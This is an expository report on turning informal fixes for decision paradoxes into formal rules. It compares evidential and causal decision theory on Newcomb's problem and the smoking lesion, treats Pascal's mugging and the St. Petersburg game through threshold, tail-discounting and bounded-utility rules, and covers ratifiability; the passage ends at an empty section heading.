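# Turning informal fixes for decision paradoxes into formal decision rules

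## What a decision rule has to specify

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when it does not know what its options would lead to. The standard answer is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. Philosophers have devised many problems in which this advice can be interpreted in ways that give different answers, or leads to a choice that hardly anyone would defend. Most of these problems have a quick reply: just take one box, just don't pay the blackmailer, just ignore absurdly small chances. Each reply is an *informal fix*, an instruction that gives the wanted answer in one paradox but leaves open how it applies to other cases. A *decision rule* is a procedure that takes any problem in a stated class and returns an option. Turning informal fixes into decision rules has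 proved hard, for reasons already visible in the two rules from which later attempts start.

### Expected utility and two ways of supposing

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. These numbers need not be proportional to money. *Decision Theory FAQ* (crazy88, 2013) gives the example of a person with no savings for whom $1 million is worth 1,000 units and $3 million only 1,500. An even chance of $3 million or nothing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,500 = 750, so this person prefers a sure $1 million, although the gamble pays $1.5 million on average. From here on, the examples use amounts of money as utilities to keep the arithmetic short.

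The expected utility of an act *a* is a sum over its possible outcomes *o*:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

Most of the difficulty comes from the word "if". The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* shows why the formula needs it. A student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that either way she will be happier not to have studied, and that she should therefore not study. Passing is worth 5 to her without studying and 1 with it, and failing is worth −2 without studying and −8 with it. Not studying *dominates*, meaning that it is better in every state of the world she has listed. But studying changes the chance of passing. If it raises that chance from 20% to 90%, studying has the higher expected utility: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, compared with 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6 for not studying.

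The probabilities have to shift with the act, and there are two ways to shift them. The textbook illustrates both with an example from history. If Germany did in fact have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, because he never did. If Germany had acquired them, he would probably have used them. In the first case, you add a claim to everything you know and adjust the rest to fit. In the second, you change one event and work out what would have followed. A rule's *supposition* is the method it uses to work out what would happen if the agent chose a given option.

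Evidential decision theory (EDT) supposes in the first way. It rates each act by the expected utility conditional on learning that you perform it:

EDT: maximise Σ P(o | a) × U(o), where P(o | a) = P(o and a) / P(a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) supposes in the second way, and rates each act by what doing it would cause. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write it with an operator that Judea Pearl devised for causal graphs, diagrams in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second:

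CDT: maximise Σ P(o | do(a)) × U(o)

Computing do(*a*) means setting the variable for the act to *a*, cutting the arrows leading into it, recalculating everything downstream, and leaving all other probabilities unchanged. EDT and CDT give the same numbers when an act correlates only with things it causes, as the student's studying does.

### Three problems that separate EDT from CDT

The best-known problem in which they differ is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb invented and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already forecast your choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if they forecast that you would take that box alone.

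| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under EDT, taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so with a 99% accurate predictor its expected utility is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. The expected utility of taking both is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. Under CDT, the choice cannot affect what is in the box, so the probability *p* that the box is full is the same for both options. Taking one box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever the value of *p*. With these sums, EDT favours taking one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

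People who take one box point out that nearly everyone who does so leaves rich. Their opponents reply that a friend who had seen inside the opaque box and wanted the best for you would advise you to take both, whatever it contained. The two sides disagree partly about what counts as success in such a case, and they haven't settled the question in more than fifty years.

Most people's intuitions about the smoking lesion problem favour CDT. In the problem, smoking is harmless, but an inborn condition causes both cancer and a liking for cigarettes. Let smoking be worth 1 and cancer −10, and let the chance of cancer be 80% given that you smoke and 20% given that you don't. EDT then rates smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, while CDT rates smoking 1 higher than abstaining whatever your chance of cancer. Defenders of EDT answer with the tickle defence, which says that a person who feels the craving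 already has evidence of the condition, and that smoking adds none. Once the agent takes the craving into account, the two probabilities are equal and EDT also favours smoking. The example is weaker than its fame suggests. Yudkowsky and Soares, who also criticise EDT, note that in a population of EDT agents nobody would smoke, so the correlation would not exist, and they recommend dropping the problem.

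The third problem, a Prisoner's Dilemma, has no predictor. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator 0. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) let an agent play against an exact deterministic copy of itself. CDT treats the copy's chance of cooperating as some fixed *p*, values cooperation at 2*p* and defection at 2*p* + 1, and so defects. EDT compares 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and so cooperates. It would also cooperate with a copy that matched it only 90% of the time, since the expected values would be 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. With an exact copy, neither player's move causes the other's, but the moves always match because the same computation produces both. Later rules start from this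 logical dependence.

### Verdicts, diagnoses and rules

A person can be confident of both a verdict and a diagnosis and still have no decision rule. A *verdict* names the right option in one particular case, such as "take one box" in Newcomb's problem. A *diagnosis* gives a reason for treating two cases differently, such as that Newcomb's problem involves a predictor who studied how you reason and the smoking lesion problem does not.

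Many people want to take one box and also to smoke. EDT as written recommends taking one box but not smoking, while CDT recommends smoking but also taking both boxes. EDT with the tickle defence recommends smoking, but the same reasoning about what you already know of yourself leads it to recommend taking both boxes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent can consistently take one box and smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares think one can, and the diagnosis above, which is theirs, is plausible. To turn it into a rule, though, they need a way to tell, for anything in the world, whether it depends on the agent's reasoning and what else would change along with it. Their formula takes these dependencies as an input, and they describe working them out from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

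A procedure can be complete and still be silly. Yudkowsky and Soares mention, as a foil, a rule that picks whichever action comes first in the alphabet. Anyone can follow it, and it happens to make the same choices as EDT: it cooperates rather than defects, one-boxes rather than two-boxes, and refrains rather than smokes. But if the options in Newcomb's problem are relabeled "take both" and "take one", the rule takes both boxes because "take both" comes first alphabetically.

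### Five things to settle

To be usable, a decision rule must specify what the options are, which kind of supposition it uses, what information its probabilities are based on, what to do when options tie or their ranking keeps changing, and which problems it covers.

A decision rule has to specify what the options are, which is harder than it looks. A deterministic program in a deterministic world will do exactly one thing, and Soares and Fallenstein ask in what sense it "could have" done anything else. The rule also has to specify whether it rates acts or decisions. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a driver faces a flooded road. Driving through may be the quickest way home, while deciding to drive through may end with a swamped car. Rating the act can therefore lead to the opposite advice from rating the decision.

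A decision rule has to define its supposition as well as name it, because "CDT" covers a family of formulas. Gibbard and Harper weight each state by the probability of the conditional "if I did this, that would be so." For a coin toss, it may be true neither that the coin would land heads nor that it would land tails, and then the weights don't add up to one. David Lewis avoided this by averaging over complete hypotheses about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on the act. The versions agree when their background assumptions hold but may differ otherwise. All of them need some ban on reasoning backwards from the act to its causes. Without one, a man at the edge of a cliff could argue that if he were to jump, it would be because he had a parachute.

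A decision rule must also specify how to divide the possibilities into states. The simplest formula multiplies the probability of each state by the utility of the act in that state, then adds the results. In Newcomb's problem, if the states are "box full" and "box empty", each with a fixed probability, taking both boxes wins by $1,000. If the states are instead "the predictor was right" (99%) and "the predictor was wrong" (1%), taking one box scores $990,000 and taking both scores $11,000. Both descriptions are accurate, and the formula has not changed. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents EDT and CDT as two restrictions on a single formula. EDT admits only states that are probabilistically independent of the act, while CDT admits only states that are causally independent of it. The rule must also specify whether the agent, when rating an option, may use the information that it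 has chosen that option.

A decision rule must also cover ties and shifting rankings. In the textbook's example, you may take one of three boxes, which are red, green and transparent. The transparent box always holds £100. If a predictor foresaw that you would take red, red holds £120 and green £130. If she foresaw green, red holds £90 and green £70. If she foresaw transparent, all three hold £100. Starting from equal probabilities, CDT rates red highest, at about £103. But once you lean towards red, you should expect that she foresaw it, and green looks better. If you then lean towards green, transparent looks better, and if you lean towards transparent, all three are level. If a tie-breaking clause then favours red, the cycle starts again. Rules that compare options two at a time can produce a different kind of cycle, by ranking A over B, B over C and C over A. The axiom of transitivity,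 which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* discusses, forbids such rankings, but it doesn't settle what an agent who has one should pick.

A decision rule must also specify the class of problems it applies to. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, defines a decision situation as a set of states, a probability measure over them, a set of options, and a utility function. Pearl's version of CDT, unlike EDT, also needs a causal graph. This class excludes problems with no probabilities and some with infinitely many outcomes, where the expected utility can fail to exist or depend on the order in which one adds the terms. Vanessa Kosoy raised a more basic objection in the comments on Finnveden's 2019 post *Formalising decision theory is hard*. She argued that decision theorists start from a finished model of the world, although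 the form of a model means little without a method for learning models of that form. An agent that met Newcomb's predictor repeatedly and learned from its winnings would come to take one box, whatever theory it appeared to follow. Her objection does not refute EDT or CDT as rules for a given model, but it does show how much they depend on being given one.

### Where EDT and CDT leave blanks

By the standard of that list, the two textbook rules are incomplete. EDT divides by P(a), the probability that the agent performs the act, so it is undefined for acts with probability zero. Yudkowsky and Soares add the usual clause excluding such acts. Consider an agent who can take either $1 or $100 and is certain of taking the $1. The clause excludes the $100, so she takes the $1. Similarly, an agent certain of taking one box, or of taking both, does so. Soares and Fallenstein point out that in a deterministic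 world a sufficiently accurate description gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform, so EDT has fewer acts to compare as the agent's model improves.

The obvious repair is to assume that no agent is ever quite certain what she will do, since a cosmic ray might always scramble her brain. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which an agent who follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses between $1 and $100. Very rarely, a ray makes her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, and if she learns that this has happened, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she practically always takes the $1. She then treats taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck, and values it at $100 − $1,000 = −$900. She therefore takes the $1, as she believed she would. If she had started out believing that she practically always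 takes the $100, EDT would have confirmed that belief instead.

The trap works only if the agent is almost certain that she won't deliberately choose the $100. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, she must put the chance of choosing it deliberately below about nine in a million. An agent with ordinary self-doubt would therefore avoid the trap. But the case exposes a gap in EDT, whose formula doesn't specify where the agent's beliefs about her own acts should come from. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that someone who is still deliberating should have no such beliefs. EDT could not then calculate its conditional probabilities, because doing so requires dividing by the probability of each act. James Joyce, who defends CDT, replied that a deliberating agent may have these beliefs but that CDT doesn't need them.

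CDT also leaves open where the agent intervenes. The do operator acts on a single variable for "the act", and someone has to decide which part of the world that variable represents. Soares and Fallenstein observe that an accurate description of a machine contains transistors but no basic item called its action. If the agent runs on several machines, or if considering some options takes so much computation that the hardware overheats, a graph with one node for the act may leave out something that matters. The choice of node can even change which option CDT recommends. Wolfgang Spohn drew a graph of Newcomb's problem with separate nodes for the decision and its execution, and argued, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, that CDT takes one box on this graph, although the same formula took both boxes earlier in this report.

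### Four ways for an informal fix to fail

Some fixes stop working when the problem changes. For example, an agent facing a copy of itself can't use "Just take one box", because that problem has no boxes.

One response is to list the right choice for each problem: taking one box, smoking, cooperating with your copy. But the agent then needs a way to tell which entry applies to a new problem. Following Gibbard and Harper, Yudkowsky and Soares turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion by renaming the variables, so that "take both boxes" becomes "smoke" and the prediction becomes the cancer. The probabilities and payoffs stay the same, so an agent who has only those cannot tell which of the two entries to use.

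A fix may sound general because it relies on the term it was supposed to define. "Disregard pathological correlations" only helps someone who already knows which correlations are pathological. "Do whatever would turn out best" doesn't specify how to work out what would happen under each option. Even "never choose a dominated option" has this fault, because whether one option dominates another depends on what you hold fixed while comparing them. The student who held her exam result fixed found that not studying dominated studying. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that each way of supposing that you choose an option has its own notion of dominance.

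Other fixes are clear enough to apply but give wrong answers in other cases. "Do what the people who end up rich do" recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but it also recommends flying business class, since business-class passengers are richer than economy passengers. "Choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad", which sounds prudent, selects a certain $1.01 over a gamble that pays either $1 or $10,001.01, in an example from crazy88.

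These failures suggest a three-step test for each proposal that follows: stating the rule in full, leaving nothing to good sense; rerunning the old cases, because a clause that repairs one verdict may spoil another; and constructing a case aimed at the new clause. EDT has already been through two rounds of this test. The clause about acts of probability zero doesn't change the verdict in Newcomb's problem for any agent with some doubt about her choice, and it fails when she is certain of taking the $1. The repair uses the possibility of cosmic rays to keep every probability above zero, but the hospital bill then gives her a reason not to take the $100.

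## Ignoring tiny probabilities

The advice to ignore absurdly small chances is a response to problems that involve no predictor and no copy of the agent. EDT and CDT agree about these problems, since betting on a coin neither affects how it lands nor gives evidence about it. Simple arithmetic shows why the advice is hard to turn into a rule.

### Two offers with absurd prices

In the St. Petersburg game, a casino flips a fair coin until it first lands heads, then pays $2ⁿ, where *n* is the number of flips. The chance of $2 is 1/2, the chance of $4 is 1/4, the chance of $8 is 1/8, and so on, so every possible length of the game adds $1 to its expected payout:

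½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The sum grows without limit, so someone who maximises expected money should pay any finite fee to play, even though three games in four pay $4 or less. Nicolaus Bernoulli raised the problem in a letter of 1713. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* credits the first influential answer to Gabriel Cramer, who wrote to Bernoulli in 1728 that sensible people value money by the use they can make of it. If utility grows as the square root of the sum won, a version of the game that pays 1, 2, 4 coins and so on is worth about 2.9 coins. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes restore the paradox. The game only has to pay 2ⁿ units of utility instead of dollars.

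Pascal's mugging, which Yudkowsky discussed in 2007 and Nick Bostrom published in 2009, involves only one finite prize. A stranger asks for a little money and promises to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in return. If you think the chance that he is telling the truth is one in 10¹⁵, paying him is worth 1,000 happy days in expectation. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, notes that if you give him any fixed chance of being able to deliver whatever he promises, and your utilities have no upper limit, a large enough promise will make you pay.

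Some replies leave expected utility unchanged. Peter Baumann argued that your confidence in the stranger should fall faster than his promised reward grows. Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, would discount the reward when there are many other, symmetric possibilities that he did not mention. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, finds it suspiciously convenient to assume that such remote possibilities always cancel exactly. Neither Baumann's reply nor Hiller and Hasan's helps with the St. Petersburg game, because the coin fixes the probabilities.

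### The threshold rule

Nicolaus Bernoulli's own answer was to count very small probabilities as zero, however much they add to the expectation. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends the same policy, on the ground that people who maximise expected utility will in some situations almost certainly end up poor and close to death for no good reason. Nicholas Smith, in a 2014 paper, held that rationality permits ignoring small chances but does not require it. Written as a rule, the policy is:

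Threshold rule: maximise Σ P(o if a) × U(o), counting only outcomes *o* with P(o if a) ≥ t

The rule requires a choice of *t*. The naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, which he took to be the chance that a man of 56 dies on a given day, a risk that reasonable people disregard. Condorcet proposed 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old's and a 37-year-old's chance of dying within 24 hours. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion but lets the threshold vary from person to person, within reason. The St. Petersburg game is then worth $13 under Buffon's threshold, $17 under Condorcet's and $50 under Monton's, because the rule counts only the first 13, 17 or 50 flips. A reasonable person might consider paying any of these prices. The mugger's one chance in 10¹⁵ is too small to count under Buffon's threshold but just large enough under Monton's, so under Monton's he still gets his money.

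Two recent defences are meant to make the choice of *t* less arbitrary. *Bounding the Long Tail*, Razdan's work on the design of AI agents, sets *t* no lower than the chance that the agent's own reasoning has broken down, because a breakdown would explain the evidence for anything less likely. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* also appeals to the limits of what we know. These arguments apply better to the mugger, whose honesty you can only guess at, than to a fair coin.

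### What counts as one outcome

Suppose someone tosses a coin 20 times and pays you $100 whatever happens. Described as "you get $100", the outcome is certain. Described by the sequence of heads and tails, there are 1,048,576 outcomes, each with a chance of about one in a million. Buffon's threshold rule ignores all of them, so it values a certain $100 at nothing. Smith's version avoids this by requiring that the threshold *t* be no larger than the probability of the likeliest outcome. This works for coins, but Beckstead and Thomas (2023) point out in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that if the prize is a random point on a continuous scale, every exact outcome has probability zero. Smith's condition would then require *t* to be zero, and the rule would ignore nothing.

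Another repair is to treat outcomes with the same utility as a single outcome. All 1,048,576 sequences then merge into one outcome, and the rule no longer ignores the $100. But suppose the payer adds a bonus of up to one cent, different for each sequence. No two prizes are now equal, so the probability of each falls below the threshold, and the rule prefers a certain $1 to a gamble that pays at least $100 however the coins land. This violates dominance. Merging nearly equal prizes would help, but the rule would then need to specify how close prizes must be to count as one outcome.

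A simpler violation involves a free ticket with a 1 in 20,000 chance of $1 million. The ticket is better than no ticket, yet the threshold rule rates them equal. An agent following the rule also wouldn't pay a cent for it. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) makes the general point that an agent who has excluded a state will refuse every bet on it. Defenders can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, and the agent then accepts the free ticket. The tie-breaker doesn't help with the gamble with the one-cent bonuses, because the rule scores one option at $1 and the other at zero, so there is no tie to break.

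### Cutting off the tails

Beckstead and Thomas, who criticize the whole approach, formulate a better version of it. An outcome is in the right tail of a gamble if the chance of getting that outcome or a better one is below *t*, and in the left tail if the chance of getting that outcome or a worse one is below *t*. *Tail discounting* ranks gambles by their expected value given that the outcome is in neither tail, and uses the tails only to break ties. In the gamble with the bonuses, it sets aside roughly the hundred best and the hundred worst sequences and values the rest at a little over $100. Pruss (2022) proposes a similar rule that trims extreme values back to a cap instead of dropping them.

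Although the way an outcome is described no longer matters, the position of the threshold matters a great deal. *Some problems with neglecting small probabilities* (Pruss 2023) describes an offer that brings a penny with a probability of 1.1*t* and a year of torture with a probability of 0.9*t*. If *t* is 1 in 10,000, the chance of the penny is 11 in 100,000 and the chance of the torture is 9 in 100,000. Both the threshold rule and the trimmed version require accepting the offer, because they ignore the torture and count the penny. The threshold causes similar jumps in the value of good outcomes. Under tail discounting, creating 10⁸⁰ happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one with a probability just above it. A mugger whose story has a probability slightly above *t* can also still get any sum he asks for. Beckstead and Thomas allow that a vague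 threshold might soften this last problem, but it is hard to see how vagueness would justify risking the torture for a penny.

Tail discounting also conflicts with *independence*, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under this axiom, if you prefer X to Y, you should also prefer a ticket for X to a ticket for Y if both tickets pay out only when the same coin lands heads. Let Y be a certain $1,000 and X a 1 in 6,000 chance of $60 million. A 1 in 6,000 chance is above the threshold, so a tail discounter prefers X to Y. But the ticket for X has only a 1 in 12,000 chance of yielding the $60 million, which the rule ignores, so the discounter prefers the ticket for Y.

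Kosonen shows how a dealer can exploit this reversal. Suppose you hold the ticket that pays $1,000 on heads, and the dealer announces that if the coin lands heads, he will offer to swap your $1,000 for X. You know that you would accept. Before the toss, you therefore have only a 1 in 12,000 chance of winning X's prize, which you value at nothing. The dealer says he will withdraw the offer if you pay him $100 now. You pay, because an even chance of $1,000 is worth $500 to you, which is $400 more than the fee. However the coin lands, you end up $100 poorer than if you had kept the ticket and turned down the swap. Philosophers call such a scheme a *money pump*.

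Barrett defends discounting but identifies another problem. Tail discounting favours a charity that will certainly save 1,000 lives over research that has one chance in 10¹⁸ of producing 10²⁷ lives. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will come about whatever you do. An outcome that good is then no longer in the tail, so the rule favours the research, even though your own chance of bringing the outcome about has not changed. Barrett prefers to apply the threshold to the difference your choice makes compared with what would have happened otherwise. This favours the charity again, but it requires a definition of "what would have happened otherwise" and makes the rule more vulnerable to the problem of small chances adding up.

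### Small risks that add up

Suppose a shortcut saves you a minute and carries a 1 in 20,000 risk of death. With *t* at 1 in 10,000, you ignore the risk and take the shortcut. The next day you do the same. After 20,000 trips, the chance that one of them has killed you is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In a 2016 reply to Smith, Yoaav Isaacs argued that anyone who ignores small probabilities while respecting dominance must be willing to run arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards.

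The natural fix is to judge the whole series as one gamble. Three trips are then enough to bring the risk above the threshold, and the 63% certainly counts. Pruss suggests that trimming can answer the worry about the long run, which he considers the biggest objection to discounting. Judging complete plans would also protect you from the dealer with the coin. The best plan at the outset is to keep the ticket, pay no fee and refuse the swap. But this works only if you stick to the plan after heads, when the swap looks better to you. Kosonen discusses this policy as "resolute choice".

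The rule must now specify how long a series is. If a series covers a lifetime, few habitual risks are small enough to ignore. Someone who expected to live forever and to meet endless muggers, each with an independent chance of being honest, might have to start paying them.

A series can also be spread over many people. In one of Kosonen's cases, a reveller fires into the air above a crowd. Each person enjoys a moment of excitement and runs a negligible risk of being hit, so by the threshold rule the shot is good for everyone, yet it will probably injure somebody. In another, many defence systems could fire at an approaching asteroid, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 100,000 systems, each with an independent 1 in 20,000 chance, firing them all would stop the asteroid with a probability above 99%. But if the operators each ignore their own system's tiny chance of success,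 none of them will fire, because firing has a small cost.

The operators could ask what they can achieve together. But then whether an operator should fire depends on how many others have the same choice, even if the others are far away and the operator cannot influence them. Under this approach, a lone operator with a 1 in 20,000 chance of saving the Earth should still not fire.

Martin Smith's *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* replaces probability with *normic risk* as the measure of which risks to ignore. Normic risk depends on how abnormal it would be for the bad outcome to happen. No sequence of 20 coin tosses is more abnormal than another, so the rule gives no reason to discard them all. But by the same reasoning, a long run of tails seems no more abnormal than any other sequence, so the St. Petersburg game would keep its infinite price.

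### Putting a ceiling on utility

The main alternative to discounting limits how good an outcome can be and leaves probabilities unchanged. Cramer had already suggested that 20 million coins are worth no more to a sensible person than 10 million. If winnings above 2²⁴ dollars, about $16.8 million, add nothing, the St. Petersburg game is worth exactly $25, because the first 24 possible game lengths contribute $1 each and all the longer ones together contribute $1. A ceiling can also justify refusing the mugger. If no outcome can be more than a million times as good as keeping your money, you should refuse whenever you think the chance that he will deliver is less than one in a million.

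The economist Kenneth Arrow recommended bounded utility for this reason, and the standard axioms for expected utility imply it. Maximizing the expectation of a bounded utility function is still expected utility maximization, so it satisfies independence and avoids the dealer's money pump. It is much more defensible than the threshold rule.

Bounded utility gives troubling verdicts near its ceiling. Beckstead and Thomas compare two gambles on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the ceiling, the first gamble is better, because the extra second of misery outweighs all the additional years. Barrett describes a worse case. Suppose you are almost certain that the world contains 10¹⁰ people, but there is one chance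 in 10¹⁸ that it contains only you. You can either add 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world is large or add one life if it is small. If 10¹⁰ lives is near enough to the ceiling, bounded utility favours the second option, even though it has only one chance in 10¹⁸ of adding anyone.

A defender can reply that the ceiling applies only to utility, the number used in choosing, and that each extra life may still have as much moral value as the last. The theory then need not imply that extra lives matter less, but it recommends the same choices. The defender could also raise the ceiling until these cases become remote, but larger promises from the mugger could then affect the decision.

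### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory faces a version of these difficulties. In their example, you are dying and hold a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then keeps offering trades that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. You accept 50,000 trades and die that night, because your final ticket, for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, had less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

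If every trade is an improvement, and "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first. That leaves three kinds of theory. A *reckless* theory accepts the last ticket. A *timid* theory refuses some trade along the way, however many years the devil offers in return. The third kind rejects transitivity.

The threshold rule is timid, but it gives the dying person little help. With *t* at 1 in 10,000, the person accepts the first 9,205 trades, because 0.999⁹²⁰⁵ is still just above the threshold, and refuses the next. By then the ticket has about a 99.99% chance of being worthless. Tail discounting stops the trades at the same point. A bounded utility function can stop them much earlier. If *y* years are worth *y*/(*y* + 1,000), the person makes six trades, keeps a 99.4% chance of a million years, and refuses the seventh trade however many years it offers. Beckstead and Thomas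 object to this timidity, but here it seems fairly sensible.

They also argue that timid theories make your choices depend on remote places. Under a ceiling, for example, the value of helping people here can shrink because life went well long ago in another galaxy. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) weakens this argument ("fanaticism" is another name for recklessness). The principle that distant matters should never affect a ranking conflicts with *stochastic dominance*, which holds that a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Compare two standard St. Petersburg games in different galaxies with two games that each yield one life less. Together, the two principles imply that the standard pair is better. But one can link the inferior games to the same coins so that, whenever one yields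 a single life, the other yields twice the standard prize minus one. Their total then always equals that of the standard pair.

Reckless agents are vulnerable to money pumps too. Kosonen describes one that holds a St. Petersburg game with an extra unit of utility added to every prize. Once the agent knows what it has won, it will pay $100 to exchange the winnings for a new ordinary game, since any finite prize is worth less than a game with infinite expected utility. Foreseeing this, the agent pays $50 in advance to have the offer withdrawn, although it could have kept its original game for nothing. Barrett concludes that money pumps give no reason to prefer recklessness to discounting. They give some reason to prefer bounded utility to both, if one can accept what it recommends when utility is near the bound.

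## Choosing only what you would not regret

In some problems, unlike a bet on a coin toss, deciding on an option is evidence about how it will turn out, so the best option can stop looking best as soon as you settle on it. The informal fix is to avoid choosing anything you would immediately regret. Philosophers have tried to turn this into a formal rule by adding a condition on deliberation to EDT or CDT.

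### Advice that changes when you take it

Gibbard and Harper took one such problem from an old story. A man meets Death in Damascus, learns that Death will come for him the next day, and flees to Aleppo. Death is waiting there, because his appointment book had listed Aleppo all along. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, gives a version with numbers. You must go to one of the two cities, and Death has already gone where he forecast that you would be. If you go to Damascus, the chance that he is there is 90%. If you go to Aleppo, the chance that he is there is only 60%. Let survival be worth 10 and death 0, and let *a* be your credence (degree of belief) that you will go to Aleppo. CDT then gives these ratings:

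Aleppo: 9 − 5a  
Damascus: 1 + 5a

If you are sure that you will go to Damascus, Aleppo looks better, by 9 to 1. But if you are sure that you will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks better, by 6 to 4, so CDT advises against whichever trip you have settled on. EDT consistently recommends Aleppo, because the chance of survival is 40% there and 10% in Damascus.

Andy Egan published a more damaging case, the Psychopath Button, in 2007. Pressing the button kills all psychopaths. You would like a world without them, but not if it meant dying yourself.

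| | You are a psychopath | You are not a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | −100 | 10 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

You put the chance that you are a psychopath at 5%. But you also think that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press, so given that you press, the chance is 95%. Given that you don't, let it be zero. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so CDT uses the 5%:

0.05 × (−100) + 0.95 × 10 = 4.5

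It therefore recommends pressing. Once you have decided to press, you have the evidence that comes with the decision, and the same formula gives

0.95 × (−100) + 0.05 × 10 = −94.5

Egan thinks pressing is plainly irrational, and most people agree. EDT assigns pressing a value of −94.5 from the start, so it recommends not pressing. But EDT also recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, so anyone who wants to take both boxes and not press the button needs another rule.

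### Jeffrey's condition

Richard Jeffrey, the leading defender of EDT, proposed in 1983 that a rational choice must be *ratifiable*: it must still look best on the supposition that you have decided on it. Let *K* range over the states of the world that you cannot affect. The value of an option B, supposing that you have decided on A, is

U_A(B) = Σ P(K | you decide on A) × U(B in K)

and A is ratifiable if U_A(A) ≥ U_A(B) for every option B.

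The condition distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. You consider how well you would do if, having decided on one box, you somehow took both. With the 99% accurate predictor, if you decide on one box, taking it is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If you decide on both, taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey could therefore defend an evidential theory that recommends taking both boxes.

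In the Psychopath Button, however, neither option is ratifiable. If you decide to press, not pressing is better by 94.5, and if you decide not to press, pressing is better by 10. Death in Damascus has no ratifiable option either. A rule that permits only ratifiable options would forbid every option in both cases, even though one option in the Psychopath Button seems sensible.

Other problems have too many ratifiable options. In Gallow's Cake in Damascus, Death is replaced by an equally accurate fairy godmother, who leaves a cake worth 10 in the city where she expects you. If you decide on Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 6 and Damascus 4. If you decide on Damascus, Damascus is worth 9 and Aleppo 1. Both trips are ratifiable, so the condition rules out neither.

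A natural amendment is to require ratifiability only when some option is ratifiable. Brian Skyrms had already described a problem for this rule in 1984. You choose one of three shells, F, G or H, after a perfect predictor has foreseen your choice. There is always $1 under F. If she foresaw that you would take F, G and H are empty. If she foresaw G, there is $9 under G and $10 under H, and if she foresaw H, there is $10 under G and $9 under H. Whoever takes G or H gets $9 and regrets not having the other shell's $10. Only F is ratifiable, so the amended rule requires you to take F and get $1 instead of $9.

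### Evidence about your own reasons

Ellery Eells tried to get the same result from EDT without a new condition. His version of the tickle defence, from the early 1980s, replaces the smoker's craving with something that every deliberating agent has, namely her own beliefs and desires. Knowledge of these is sometimes called a *metatickle*. Whatever the predictor detected in you, Eells reasoned, it can influence your choice only by way of what you believe and want. If you know what you believe and want, you already have all the evidence that your choice could provide. Writing *T* for this knowledge,

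P(K | A and T) = P(K | T)

for every option A. The chance that the opaque box is full is then the same whichever option you consider, so EDT takes both boxes, as CDT does.

Gallow objects that the equation need not hold. People don't always know their own credences and desires. Even someone who does may not know exactly how those credences and desires will produce a choice, and then the choice is still informative. A theory of rational choice should also let us judge people who choose without thinking or who follow some other theory. Their choices therefore carry evidence that no metatickle has supplied.

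Where Eells's defence works, it turns EDT into CDT, so EDT also loses its good verdict on the button. If your self-knowledge fixes the chance that you are a psychopath at *p*, whether or not you press, both theories assign pressing a value of 10 − 110*p* and recommend it whenever *p* is below 1/11.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

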